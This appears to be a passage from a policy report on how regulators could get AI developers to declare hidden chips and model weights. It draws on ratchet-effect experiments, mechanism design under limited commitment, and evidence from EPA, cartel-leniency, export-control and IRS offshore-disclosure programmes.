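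In the first stage every firm charged a rent of 15 points. A talented worker could earn 35 points by producing a lot or 22.5 by producing little. The second stage lasted twice as long, and the firm chose a rent of either 30 or 66 points after seeing the worker's first-stage output. A talented worker earned 69 points in total by producing a lot at first and then paying the high rent, but 92.5 by producing little at first and then paying the low rent.

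In the basic version, talented workers chose high output 93% of the time in the five opening rounds, which had no second stage. Once there was a second stage, they held back and chose low output in 61% of first stages. Firms charged the high rent after 92.5% of high outputs and only 12% of low ones, so a talented worker would earn about 88 points on average by holding back and about 72 by choosing high output. Four of the 14 talented workers still chose high output every time.

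No participant received a promise that the firm wouldn't use what it learned, but the rounds without a second stage come close to one, because the firm had no chance to use it. These rounds always came first, so practice could explain part of the change. It can't explain all of it, because the same workers chose high output 95% of the time in the second stage, when they again faced no later rent.

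The ratchet effect almost disappeared when participants could change partners. When two firms made offers to each worker, talented workers always chose high output in the first stage. After a high output, firms charged the high rent only 30% of the time, and workers who faced it nearly always left for the other firm. When each firm could instead choose between two workers, talented workers chose high output 88% of the time, since a worker who held back might not get the second contract anyway.

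A developer has only one regulator in each place where it operates, so its position is closest to the version without competition. But it can sometimes move its chips abroad, and a government that fears losing them might treat an honest developer more gently. The same fear might also stop the government from imposing measures the public needs.

Because students may not behave like executives, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, compared Chinese students with Chinese managers who had dealt with planners in their own work. Both groups learned to hide their productivity only gradually, and some participants never did. Multiplying the payments by five made participants play more strategically from the start. When the instructions explicitly described planners and managers, the managers also played more strategically, while the students hardly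 changed.

Charness and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Chaudhuri, in which most participants revealed their type and their partners often did not use this information to their own advantage. They suggest that the game may have been too complicated and the instructions too abstract. People seem to hide information once they understand how someone will use it against them, which can take a while. A developer with experienced lawyers and many millions of dollars at stake will probably understand sooner than a student.

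### Why the truth needs a binding promise

Economists who design rules often rely on the revelation principle. Under this principle, if a regulator can reach a result with forms, fees and negotiations, it can also reach that result by asking each company for the truth and making sure that no company gains by lying.

Suppose that under the existing rules the developer would omit its leased building, bear the $3 million cost of hiding it and escape part of next year's requirements. The regulator could work this out and offer to treat the developer exactly as if it had hidden the building, provided it declares all 42,000 chips and pays $3 million. The developer would be no worse off, and the regulator would know about the building.

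A safe-harbour assurance works only if the regulator keeps its word after hearing the developer's answer. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, point out that someone who tells the truth also gives the other side the information needed to exploit them. If the regulator can't commit to ignoring the answer, the developer may prefer to lie, and the revelation principle in its usual form no longer holds.

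*Consumer Standards as a Strategic Device to Mitigate Ratchet Effects* (Fiocco and Strausz, 2014) summarises a 2001 result by Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz on what a regulator can achieve without committing to how it will use what firms disclose. The regulator can still ask each firm what type it is, and the truth is still one of the firm's best answers. But a lie may be equally good, and the regulator may do best under a scheme in which some firms lie some of the time. In the middle row of the table, for example, a large developer loses $8 million on average whether it declares or hides, so a third of large developers can hide without doing any worse. Without commitment, even well-designed rules may achieve no more than this kind of partial disclosure.

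### Limiting what the regulator learns

Bester and Strausz assumed that the regulator sees every answer. In Doval and Skreta's scheme, each developer instead reports privately, and the regulator receives only a message indicating how likely the developer is to be of each type. The designer of the rules chooses how precise this message is, and therefore how much the regulator learns. The regulator's beliefs must still be correct on average. If half of all developers are large, its estimates of the chance that a developer is large must average one half across all the messages it receives.

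An independent registrar could fill this role for AI developers. Suppose every developer gives the registrar its true chip count, and lying to the registrar costs a developer $6 million on average. Out of every seven large developers, the registrar picks one at random and puts it on the list of small developers. It names the other six to the regulator as large.

A developer on the small list then has a seven-in-eight chance of being small, so a large developer on that list bears only $1 million of the $8 million in requirements. A large developer that tells the registrar the truth is put on the small list one time in seven and loses $7 million on average. One that lies is always put on the small list, but the $6 million cost of lying and the $1 million in requirements also add up to $7 million, so it has no reason to lie. The regulator identifies 86% of large developers, compared with 67%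 when it collects the declarations itself.

In this example, the regulator learns more because someone prevents it from learning everything. Doval and Skreta find a similar benefit for a seller who deals with the same buyer over two periods. The seller can earn more by combining fixed prices with a form of rationing than with the best fixed prices alone.

A simpler way to blur a declaration is to report in bands. If the form asked only whether a company had between 30,000 and 50,000 chips, the developer could tick the box without revealing whether it had more than 41,000. Bands could be enough for officials who want to know roughly how much compute a country has. They would be much less useful for finding a leased building or a copy of a model's weights, because an inspector needs an address. A registrar also only shifts the problem of commitment, since developers have to believe that it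 will keep their figures from the government, even after a scandal.

### Can a regulator draw conclusions from silence?

The regulator may not need to promise anything, according to an argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. They mainly considered sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. If a seller can prove the quality of its goods but says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the worst. All sellers except those with the worst goods therefore disclose their quality, which economists call unravelling.

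Suppose a regulator knows that five companies have left 0, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 chips off their declarations, but not which company left off which number. If all five keep quiet, the regulator treats each as though it had hidden the average, 20,000. The companies with 0 and 10,000 would benefit from proving their numbers. Once they do, the average among the silent companies rises to 30,000, so the company with 20,000 comes forward as well. The average then rises to 35,000, and the company with 30,000 follows. Only the company with 40,000 is left, so the regulator can infer its number even if it stays silent.

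The unravelling argument holds only if companies can prove their claims at little cost and the regulator knows that each of them has something to report. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop when outsiders are unsure whether a manager has any information to disclose. A register of AI holdings has the same weakness, because a company with no hidden model can't prove that it has none.

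Suppose that of 100 companies, 80 have no unreported model, 10 have a minor one that would justify new requirements costing $1 million, and 10 have a dangerous one that would justify requirements costing $19 million. If they all stay silent and the regulator sets requirements by the average, each company pays $2 million. The companies with a minor model therefore disclose it and pay $1 million each instead. This raises the average for the remaining 90 only to about $2.1 million, so those with a dangerous model stay silent and save almost $17 million each. The 80 companies with no unreported model cannot prove it, so each also pays about $2.1 million for requirements it does not need.

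In practice, a regulator could hardly impose requirements on all 90 companies just because a few might be hiding something. Courts would probably want evidence about each company. And if silent companies faced no requirements, even those with a minor model would have no reason to disclose it.

Unravelling is more plausible for chips than for weights. Officials can see from chip makers' sales records that a company has something to explain, so they can treat a refusal to answer as suspicious. Copies of weights leave no such record, so the regulator can infer little from silence, and a believable safe-harbour promise matters more for getting companies to disclose.

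### Reasons to refuse a non-use commitment

A regulator may have good reasons to keep the right to use what it learns. One reason is that a declaration may reveal a danger, such as a contractor keeping a copy of a dangerous model on a poorly protected server. An official who had promised not to use the declaration would have to break the promise or leave the copy there, and no responsible government would agree in advance to leave it. This seems a decisive objection to a promise without exceptions, but it is a weaker objection to a promise not to fine the company, because officials can secure a server without fining anyone.

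The regulator may also be unable to keep the promise. Laffont and Tirole justify their assumption of no commitment mainly by observing that one administration can't bind the next. Freixas and colleagues add that a planner who is free to change the rules may not be believable even while still in office. Other authorities might also use the company's declaration. If the company thinks that three of them each have an independent 5% chance of obtaining and using it, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. With $50 million at stake, declaring would then cost the company about $7 million on average. The company in the opening example would stay silent even if the regulator charged it nothing for the violation. These are reasons to seek the promise from a legislature rather than from a single agency, but they don't show that the promise would be a bad idea.

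Freixas and colleagues also mention that a planner may later learn something new from another source. To commit fully, it would have to state in advance how it would respond to every possible discovery. This is especially hard in AI. A regulator that promised in January not to tighten the rules for declared clusters might learn in June that a new training method had made clusters of that size much more dangerous. In theory the best promise would cover this case, but nobody knows how to list all such cases.

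Finally, immunity may reward wrongdoing. Suppose the law requires two developers to spend $30 million each on protecting their weights. One complies, while the other spends nothing, admits this under a non-use commitment and keeps the $30 million. The developer that complied is $30 million worse off than its rival and may not comply again. The regulator could make the other developer hand over its savings, as the EPA can, but r would then be at least $30 million. Under the figures above, no company would confess on those terms, because silence costs only $20 million on average. When a violation saves this much and is this unlikely to be detected, the regulator must choose between being fair to the compliant developer and learning about the violation. Better detection would ease the choice. If p were 45% and registration costs were $15 million, the company would confess and repay its savings.

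Officials also want to use declarations to write better rules for the whole industry. Developers might accept this if the industry had thousands of companies, because each declaration would have little effect on the rules. But in 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security expected its reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies. A general rule based on their declarations would fall mainly on the companies that had made them, so a promise that still let officials write such rules would leave much of the ratchet effect in place.

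### Choosing a different regulator

A government that can't bind a regulator's later decisions can still choose who makes them. Two groups of economists have studied whether this choice would weaken the ratchet effect, and they disagree about what kind of regulator to appoint.

Fiocco and Strausz favour a strict regulator who cares only about consumers, not firms' profits. In their model, an efficient firm pretends to be inefficient because the regulator will later pay a supposedly inefficient firm enough to cover its higher costs. A strict regulator is more willing to let such a firm produce less, or nothing, so pretending is less profitable. They find that appointing a strict regulator works when efficient firms are fairly common. When they are rare, the government does better with a regulator who shares its priorities.

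Evans, Levine and colleagues (2011), in *Delegation to Independent Regulators and the Ratchet Effect*, find that a regulator friendlier to industry can help, because efficient firms are more willing to reveal that they are efficient when they expect to keep some of their profits afterwards. Their model differs in several ways, including a cost of taxation that grows faster than the revenue raised, and they had to use simulations to compare the overall benefits.

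The two results are less contradictory than they look, because both regulators narrow the gap between what a firm gets by revealing itself and what it gets by pretending. In the chip example the gap is $8 million. A strict regulator could halve it by imposing $4 million of security measures on developers that claim to be small, and a friendly one could do so by requiring only $4 million of measures from large developers. If hiding cost $6 million, either change would stop developers from hiding. But the strict regulator would burden companies that really are small, and the friendly one would leave large clusters less secure, so a government would have to decide which harm it would rather accept.

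### Narrower promises

A regulator could promise not to use what a company tells it to punish past violations, but keep the right to use it when writing new rules. Suppose the 10% chance of losing $50 million consists of $20 million in penalties and lawsuits over what the company has already done and $30 million from stricter rules in future. The promise removes $2 million of the average cost and leaves $3 million. The company from the opening example would then declare if the regulator charged it $2 million or less for the violation. Without the promise, it would declare only if the charge were zero.

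Such a promise has the advantage of leaving officials free to act on continuing violations and new dangers, but it does not help a company that has broken no rule and fears only next year's requirements. It would help the developer with the unreported model much more than the one that wants to keep its chip count below 41,000.

The regulator could also make a broad promise with an exception for imminent danger. The exception would matter little to most companies, but it would discourage those the regulator most needs to hear from. If a company sees a 2% chance that its declaration will reveal such a danger, and would lose $100 million if officials shut down its model, the exception costs it $2 million on average. It would still declare if r were $3 million or less. A company that knows its model is poorly protected might put the chance at 30%, in which case the exception costs it $30 million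 on average and no discount is large enough to make up for that.

The regulator could reduce this problem by limiting what officials may do under the exception. If they could order the company to secure its model but could not fine it or use the facts in a lawsuit, the loss might be $10 million instead of $100 million. The badly protected company would then expect to lose $3 million and would declare if r were $2 million or less. It would also have a reason to improve its security before filing, which is what the regulator wants. The exception's wording matters too, because an exception for "national security" could cover almost anything in a declaration. A law can define danger more narrowly, as Anthropic's draft bill does with numerical thresholds.

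The promise could also expire. Freixas and colleagues show that firms reveal their productivity when they care little enough about the second period, and a long delay before officials may use a declaration has much the same effect. If a developer discounts future costs by 20% a year, $8 million of requirements six years from now is equivalent to $2.7 million today. That is less than the $3 million cost of hiding the leased building, so the developer would declare. However, six years may be longer than the chips stay useful, and the regulator would have given up most of its uses for the number. If better inspections raised the cost of hiding to $6 million, a two-year delay would be enough.

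## Have regulated companies disclosed more when promised lighter penalties?

Unlike researchers who run laboratory experiments, who know about every accident, including those that participants hide, researchers who study real companies see only the violations that companies disclose or inspectors discover. They don't know the total number of violations, so it is hard to tell whether a promise of leniency works. Suppose companies disclose 100 violations one year and 150 the next, after a regulator has offered lighter penalties. The companies may have become more honest, disclosing 15% of 1,000 violations instead of 10%, or they may have gone on disclosing 10% while violations rose to 1,500.

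### What firms disclosed to the EPA

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* reports that EPA's Audit Policy reduces or waives the gravity part of a firm's penalty only if the firm discloses the violation within 21 days of discovering it, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another. The firm must also come forward before officials or a private plaintiff prompt it. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused or might cause serious harm.

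Some of these conditions would work poorly for an AI register. The company in the opening example had six weeks to file its declaration. If its staff found the unreported model at the end of the first week and its lawyers waited to include it in the finished declaration, the company would miss a 21-day deadline by two weeks. The exclusion for serious harm could also rule out a dangerous model, the kind a regulator would most want to hear about.

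EPA can be generous in applying the policy. National Law Review's *Ultium Cells LLC and General Motors Company Enter Consent Agreement* describes a settlement over three chemicals that the battery maker Ultium imported. EPA waived the whole gravity part of the penalty on three counts, including one for using the chemicals for six weeks after Ultium discovered the problem.

Pfaff and Sanchirico found that firms rarely disclosed actual pollution under EPA's Audit Policy. They coded EPA's files on 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, and compared these with violations EPA pursued through ordinary enforcement in the same years. Failures to report, notify or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17% of the others.

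The disclosed violations were also less serious, judging by the fines before any discount. These fines averaged $5,674 per violation, compared with $17,800 in ordinary cases that EPA decided itself and $527,236 in cases that went to court. Most of the gap remained when Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations of the same law. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, the average was $9,672 for disclosed violations and $40,522 for violations in ordinary cases that EPA decided.

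A few large companies disclosed most of the violations, and 35 of the 137 cases accounted for about nine-tenths of them. EPA publicised 600 violations at 314 sites, but 511 of these were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. An AI regulator could likewise report a large number of disclosed violations if one developer admitted leaving the same field blank on 500 forms.

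Firms may have disclosed mostly paperwork because they still had to pay back whatever they had saved by breaking the rule. If the gravity part is a share x of the whole fine, and p is the detection probability, a firm that qualifies for the full discount saves money by confessing when

x > 1 − p

GTE had saved $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, while the gravity part of its fine came to $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Confessing was therefore cheaper even if GTE saw only a 3% chance that EPA would find out. If a firm had saved half of the total fine by not installing a filter, confessing would be cheaper only if it saw a more than 50% chance of being caught. EPA's formula would encourage a developer that forgot to register a model to confess, because the developer has saved very little. It would give much less encouragement to a developer that had hidden a cluster to avoid spending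 millions on security.

Pfaff and Sanchirico consider other explanations too. Some firms may have disclosed minor violations to distract EPA from major ones, or to make a good impression and reduce later inspections. Reporting failures may be cheaper to find than leaks. A private plaintiff can generally do little with a reporting failure that a firm has corrected and disclosed, but may be able to sue over the harm from an illegal discharge. EPA's data could not show which explanation was right. Each could apply to AI developers.

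Ordinary enforcement does not show the true mix of violations, because inspectors choose where to look. If they look mainly for pollution, they will find few missing forms. Paperwork failures could therefore be much more than 17% of all violations, and the firms' disclosures less skewed toward paperwork than they seem.

Many firms may also have audited themselves, fixed what they found and told nobody. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that EPA might count this as a success, since the pollution stops either way. They propose reducing fines for firms whose own audits later help EPA to detect a violation, whether or not the firms disclosed it. This would not work for a register, because if a developer quietly improved the security of an undeclared building, officials still would not know about the building.

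### Do inspections prompt confessions?

If the reporting condition holds outside the laboratory, firms should disclose violations more often when they expect inspectors to catch them. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, tested this with a large data set on the Audit Policy. Consistent with the theory, they found that organisations were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently experienced certain enforcement measures, such as inspections, or if the law gave them immunity for the violations they disclosed.

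But EPA does not inspect facilities at random. If inspectors concentrate on facilities with poor equipment or a bad record, those facilities also have more violations to disclose. An inspection can also teach a firm about a rule it did not know it was breaking. In both cases, firms would disclose more after an inspection even if they had not become more afraid of being caught.

By contrast, *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased the use of the Audit Policy, and concluded that regulators could do relatively little to encourage confession. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy but that officials had caught breaking an environmental law. Large companies were more likely than small ones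 to use the policy.

Comparing companies that confess with companies that officials catch could hide the effect of inspections, because frequent inspections also make a company more likely to be caught. Suppose EPA inspects 1,000 violators often and 1,000 rarely. Frequent inspections double both the share that confess, from 5% to 10%, and the share that officials catch, from 10% to 20%. The often-inspected group then supplies 100 of the 150 companies that confess and 200 of the 300 that officials catch. Two-thirds of each sample would have faced frequent inspections, so a researcher comparing the samples would see no difference.

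This makes *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* weak evidence against an effect of inspections. Neither study could include companies whose violations went undetected, so neither could measure what share of violators confessed.

### Do firms that confess behave better afterwards?

A regulator may also want to know whether it can trust a company that has disclosed violations. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, first published as a working paper in 2008, studied facilities that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves. On average, these facilities later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less.

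Toffel and Short found a strong improvement among facilities with clean records, but no evidence of one among facilities with a history of violations. If the same were true of AI developers, a confession would be a good sign from a company that had always filed on time, but weak evidence about the next declaration from a company with a history of missing reports.

In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that the leniency they received was therefore warranted. They also found that regulators treated disclosure as a rough sign that a firm was policing itself well, and shifted enforcement away from those firms.

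These inspections complicate the finding on compliance, because inspectors will record fewer violations at a firm they visit less often, even if nothing has improved. The fall in accidental pollution is more persuasive, provided that the facilities recorded their accidents honestly. Firms also chose whether to disclose, and a well-run firm may be more likely both to disclose a violation and to prevent the next one. The studies therefore support using disclosure as a signal about a firm, but do not establish that disclosing made firms behave better.

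Short later studied when such promises lead to real changes. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that firms that commit to policing themselves comply better only under certain conditions, and that watching them works better than warning them. A regulator that stopped inspecting an AI developer as a reward for confessing could therefore undo part of the benefit. The developer could also admit to a minor violation, such as a missing form, to avoid an inspection that might find a more serious one in a leased building.

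### The chemical industry opens its files

In 1991 EPA gave chemical companies a one-time chance to search their records and submit information they should already have reported. Since 1977, American law had required anyone who made, imported, processed or distributed a chemical to tell EPA immediately about information suggesting a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA found in enforcement cases that some companies were explaining away serious results, such as tumours in animals. Some companies complained that the very high penalties discouraged them from looking through old studies.

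Under EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other late study, up to a total of $1 million. In exchange, the agreement settled all civil and administrative claims under the reporting rule for the studies the company submitted. The company could calculate its total penalty before signing. The agreement was also a contract, whereas the later Audit Policy was only guidance for EPA's staff.

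The cap mattered most to companies with many studies. A company reached the $1 million cap with its 167th ordinary study and paid nothing for any after that, so a company with 500 would pay an average of $2,000 each. This removed a reason to withhold the rest, but it also made it tempting to submit studies that the law did not require, because including a doubtful study cost nothing, while leaving it out might bring a full penalty.

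EPA could still impose its ordinary penalties for any reportable study a company omitted. A company official had to certify that the final report was "true, accurate, and complete". A company that broke the agreement could lose the reduced rates even on the studies it had submitted. EPA also warned that it intended to pursue violations by companies that did not take part.

The first version of the agreement treated each submitted study as a violation, which would count as a separate previous violation if the company broke the reporting rule again. After correspondence with the industry, EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) allowed companies to pay without admitting or denying violations, and treated all of a company's submissions as a single previous violation. These changes kept the penalty amounts the same but limited how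 EPA and others could later use the disclosures. For example, an admission might have helped someone suing over a chemical.

EPA also extended the deadline for submissions from October 1991 to February 1992 and allowed companies with many records to ask for more time. It promised a guide with about 150 examples of earlier reports, because it did not want companies to adopt a "data dump" strategy of sending in everything they had.

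EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* records settlements with 123 companies by 1996, so the cap limited total penalties to $123 million. Accounts of the programme commonly put the number of studies at more than 10,000. Companies had to send each study with its own cover letter. If each study counted as one notice, 10,000 studies would make up about two-fifths of the 25,222 risk notices of all kinds that EPA received between 1977 and mid-December 2025. EPA now expects about 552 notices a year, so the studies would equal about 18 years of ordinary reporting.

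The number of late studies suggests that companies had left a great deal unreported, but not that they had all hidden it deliberately. Some had applied a looser test of what counted as a substantial risk, and EPA conceded that the rule required scientific judgement. Others probably sent studies they did not need to. Nobody knows how many reportable studies remained unreported, either at these companies or at those that never signed. EPA offered the discount while threatening stricter enforcement, so the surge cannot show how much the discount achieved alone.

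Even so, the programme is encouraging for a one-off declaration of AI holdings. Companies searched old records and paid penalties for what they found, under terms that fixed the amounts in advance, limited how the disclosures could be used later and kept a penalty for omissions. An AI regulator could also set fixed penalties, perhaps with one rate for an unreported model and another for each undeclared building. It should be more careful about capping the total, since a developer that had reached the cap could add ten large clusters to its declaration without paying any more.

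The regulator would also need enough staff to read the answers. In October 2025, the EPA announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notifications of chemical risks, over 900 of which it had passed to other parts of the agency (EPA, 2025). At 552 notifications a year, that backlog amounts to more than five years of reports. A developer's declaration that its model weights are poorly protected would be of little use if the regulator took that long to read it.

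The duty to report what a company learns can also reward companies that learn little. According to EPA, nearly all risk notices come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford the toxicity tests that produce most notices. EPA bases its yearly estimate on 35 companies sending about 16 notices each. Other companies may send few notices because their chemicals are safe or because nobody has tested them.

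### Cartel members who fear their partners

Price-fixing cartels are also hard for officials to discover. In August 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee that, if no investigation was under way, the first cartel member to confess would escape prosecution, along with its cooperating executives.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found a way to judge leniency's effects from the number of cartels discovered, without knowing how many existed. Suppose there are 100 cartels and officials discover 10% of them each year. If leniency doubles the discovery rate, discoveries first rise from 10 to 20. If it also discourages companies from forming new cartels, and the number of cartels falls to 40, discoveries fall to eight. A rise followed by a fall below the original level would suggest that leniency had improved both detection and deterrence. In Miller's model,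 better detection alone would raise discoveries but would not later push them below that level.

Miller found this pattern in the Justice Department's cartel cases over 20 years. The method depends on a model of how cartels form and collapse, and on a single policy change in one country. Changes in fines or in the department's priorities during the 1990s could have contributed to the pattern.

*The Effects of Global Leniency Programs on Margins and Mergers* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2019) compared companies in 63 countries that adopted leniency laws at different times. Companies' profit margins fell after the laws passed, as expected if cartels were breaking up. Margins appear in company accounts whether or not anybody confesses, so the study largely avoids the problem of not knowing how many cartels go undetected. It also found more mergers afterwards, which suggests that some companies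 merged instead of colluding illegally. Brenner (2009) found that the European Union's first leniency programme brought officials more information and shortened investigations, but saw no clear sign that it had made cartels less stable.

Together, these studies are the best field evidence that a safe harbour can reveal hidden wrongdoing and discourage more of it. But a cartel member has a special reason to confess, because only the first to confess receives full protection and any partner could confess first. An AI developer that hides chips in its own building has no such partner. The nearest equivalents are a cloud provider, a chip supplier or an employee who wants a reward for reporting it. If none of them knows about the building or has a reason to report it, a regulator should not expect leniency to work as well as it does against cartels.

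### Companies that export controlled technology

American export controls are the closest case to a register of AI hardware. BIS, the export-control agency that made the 2024 reporting proposal, invites companies to disclose their own violations.

Under BIS's penalty guidelines, a voluntary disclosure generally halves the starting point for a fine. On that basis alone, a company would save money by disclosing only if it thought it had more than a 50% chance of being caught. In practice, disclosing is often more favourable than this suggests, because BIS closes most disclosures of minor violations with a warning letter or no action.

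In September 2024, BIS also added to the guidelines that a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation counts against a company when BIS sets the fine. If this raised the fine for a hidden violation from $100 million to $150 million, while the fine for a disclosed one stayed at $50 million, a company would expect to save money by disclosing if it thought its chance of being caught was above one in three. BIS could in principle apply the same rule to a developer that found undeclared chips and decided not to report them, though it would need evidence of the decision, such as an internal email.

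BIS decides only on civil penalties, while the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and has its own policy on disclosure. In 2024 it declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma, a supplier of laboratory products, after the company promptly disclosed that an employee had helped send its products to China with false export documents. The employee pleaded guilty. Prosecuting the employee but not the company encourages a company's board to disclose violations, but it may also lead employees who took part in them to hide them from the board.

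Recent chip cases show what companies risk when they do not report their own violations. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Prosecutors gave it no credit for voluntary disclosure. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that people set up replica servers. People willing to do that are unlikely to admit to an incomplete inventory in return for a smaller fine.

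These cases cannot show how often chip exporters disclose violations. BIS receives several hundred disclosures a year across all kinds of goods, and a company that discloses a minor chip violation and receives a warning letter will rarely appear in the news. The public record therefore consists mostly of companies that did not disclose and were caught. It omits most companies that disclosed and all those that stayed silent and were never caught.

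### Estimating what nobody disclosed

A regulator can estimate how many companies have violations they didn't disclose by inspecting a random sample of the silent ones. Suppose 300 companies disclose a violation and 3,000 disclose nothing. If officials inspect 200 of the silent companies and find violations at ten, then about 5% of all the silent companies, or 150, probably have undisclosed violations. The regulator would then estimate that about two-thirds of violators had disclosed, and could repeat the inspections after changing the penalty discount to see whether that share changed. If inspectors miss half of the companies with violations, the number of silent violators is about 300, and only half of all violators have disclosed.

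Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest a trial to test whether firms disclose small violations in the hope of fewer inspections. EPA would announce in selected areas that disclosure will not affect a firm's chance of inspection. If disclosures of small violations then fell in those areas but not elsewhere, this would suggest that firms had been using them as a distraction.

Neither method would work as well with AI developers. BIS expected its rule to cover at most 15 of them, which is too few to compare two groups reliably. A regulator could inspect all of them instead, but it still could not be sure it had found every copy of the model weights.

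## Have owners declared hidden assets and weapons under an amnesty?

A company that admits to filing a report late loses little beyond the fine, but one that admits to hiding 2,000 chips may also lose the chips or the freedom to use them as it likes. The closest precedents for a register of AI holdings are therefore offers that asked owners to reveal something they still possessed. Americans with secret bank accounts abroad, owners of newly banned rifles and governments with chemical weapons have all received such offers.

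### Secret accounts and the 2009 offer

Americans owe tax on their worldwide income, and anyone with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must also report those accounts every year. For decades the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, could rarely check whether people complied, because foreign banks, unlike American ones, generally did not tell it what their customers earned. Then Bradley Birkenfeld, a former employee of the Swiss bank UBS, revealed that the bank was helping Americans evade tax. In 2008 a federal judge allowed the IRS to demand details of UBS customers whose names it did not yet know. The US government asked for details of 52,000 customers and eventually obtained them for about 4,450.

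In March 2009 the IRS offered terms to anyone with an undeclared account who was not yet under investigation. Participants would avoid criminal prosecution by paying six years of back taxes with interest, a penalty of 20% of those taxes, and another of 20% of the account's value. According to GAO's *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2013), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, the IRS advertised such programmes by publishing the terms together with the news that it knew, or would soon know, the names of some account holders.

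For an owner with $1 million abroad, the penalty on the account came to $200,000. Outside the programme, the penalty for deliberately failing to report an account was $100,000 or half the balance, whichever was greater, for each violation. If the IRS penalised only one year, the owner would owe $500,000, so confessing was cheaper for anyone who saw more than a 40% chance of detection. If it penalised two years, a 20% chance was enough. (This leaves out back taxes, which made confession less attractive, and the risk of prison, which made it more so.)

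Because the penalty was uniform, owners could calculate it before they came forward. But owners who hadn't known the reporting rule faced the same penalty as those who had deliberately hidden their accounts. GAO found participants who had opened accounts in their home countries before they emigrated and said they had never heard of the rule. Participants owed a median of about $16,000 in tax and interest, and the median account penalty was about $108,000.

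The IRS later separated the two groups. It raised the standard account penalty to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012, while creating cheaper routes for small or innocent failures. According to the IRS's *Offshore Voluntary Compliance Efforts Top $10 Billion* (2016), 55,800 people in the main programmes had paid $9.9 billion, or about $177,000 each. Another 48,000 had used the streamlined route and paid about $450 million, or $9,400 each. When that route opened, taxpayers decided whether they qualified, and the IRS could audit them and charge more if it disagreed. An AI regulator could offer a similar route to a developer that says it overlooked a leased building.

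About 15,000 people joined the first programme and 18,000 came forward in 2011, but only 600 did so in 2017. The IRS (2018) decided to close the programme, citing better reporting by third parties and greater awareness of the rules. The decline could mean that most owners had already declared their accounts, or that the remaining owners had found better ways to hide theirs.

### Owners who declared without confessing

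Most of the people who responded to the crackdown never joined the programme. Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, used confidential tax records to count people who began to report foreign accounts. About 40,000 US residents did so each year from 2005 to 2008, and about 90,000 did in 2009. Of the 50,000 extra people, about 15,000 entered the programme. The other 35,000 started reporting their accounts as if they had just opened them. Tax officials use the term "quiet disclosure" for cases where the owner also corrects old tax returns, but Johannesen and colleagues use it for both.

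A quiet discloser avoided the programme's penalties but could still be prosecuted if the IRS found the earlier evasion. People with large accounts or accounts in Switzerland, who had the most reason to fear discovery, were more likely to choose the programme.

Some of the 35,000 may have been honest taxpayers who had only just learned of the form, and the IRS told such people to file it without joining the programme. But several patterns suggest that many had been evading tax. New reports from US residents rose by 200% among people with an account in a tax haven and by 65% among others, while new reports from filers living abroad hardly changed. The number of people reporting an account in the Cayman Islands for the first time rose from about 300 to 4,500. Johannesen and colleagues also found that new filers began to report more income from capital, but not more income of other kinds. American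 banks' reports to the IRS did not account for the increase, so the additional income probably came from abroad.

GAO searched for taxpayers outside the programme who had filed both late or amended tax returns and late or amended account reports, and identified 10,595 possible quiet disclosures. The IRS had identified only several hundred. It found more of them by accident than by any other method, when staff were redirecting tax returns that programme participants had sent to the wrong address. GAO's search would have missed anyone who reported an old account as new without amending earlier returns.

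GAO worried that people would stop joining the programme if they could declare quietly and pay less. The IRS would also lose information, because participants had to name their banks and advisers, and it used those names to pursue other evaders. The IRS could therefore make plenty of use of a disclosure even after promising not to prosecute the person who made it.

The crackdown led owners to newly declare accounts holding about $100 billion. One estimate put all American household wealth offshore at around $1 trillion at the time, so this was about a tenth of the total. Some of the rest had already been declared, so the share of hidden wealth that owners revealed was somewhat higher. For example, if $300 billion had already been declared, that share would be one-seventh.

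Better figures for the total came only after foreign banks began reporting their American customers. A law passed in 2010 pressed them to do so, with the first reports due in 2015. *The Offshore World According to FATCA* uses these reports to estimate that American taxpayers held about $4 trillion in foreign accounts, almost half of it in tax havens. This figure includes declared money and comes from a later period, so subtracting the earlier disclosures from it would not show how much people were still hiding in 2009.

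The 2009 figures also can't separate the effect of leniency from the effect of the threat, because both began at the same time. But 35,000 people responded without accepting the government's offer, which suggests that the higher probability of detection accounted for much of the response.

### Did the offer encourage more evasion?

An offer of leniency can tempt people to hide money now and confess later if detection becomes more likely. *Voluntary disclosure of evaded taxes* (Langenmayr, 2017) tested whether this happened after the 2009 programme began. It compared American deposits in offshore centres, as a share of the American economy, with those of a weighted mix of other countries (77% Canada, the rest Austria, Luxembourg and Sweden) that had closely followed the American figures before 2009. Afterwards, American deposits were higher than those of the comparison group. The gap was unusually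 large compared with those found when the same test treated other countries as if they had introduced a programme.

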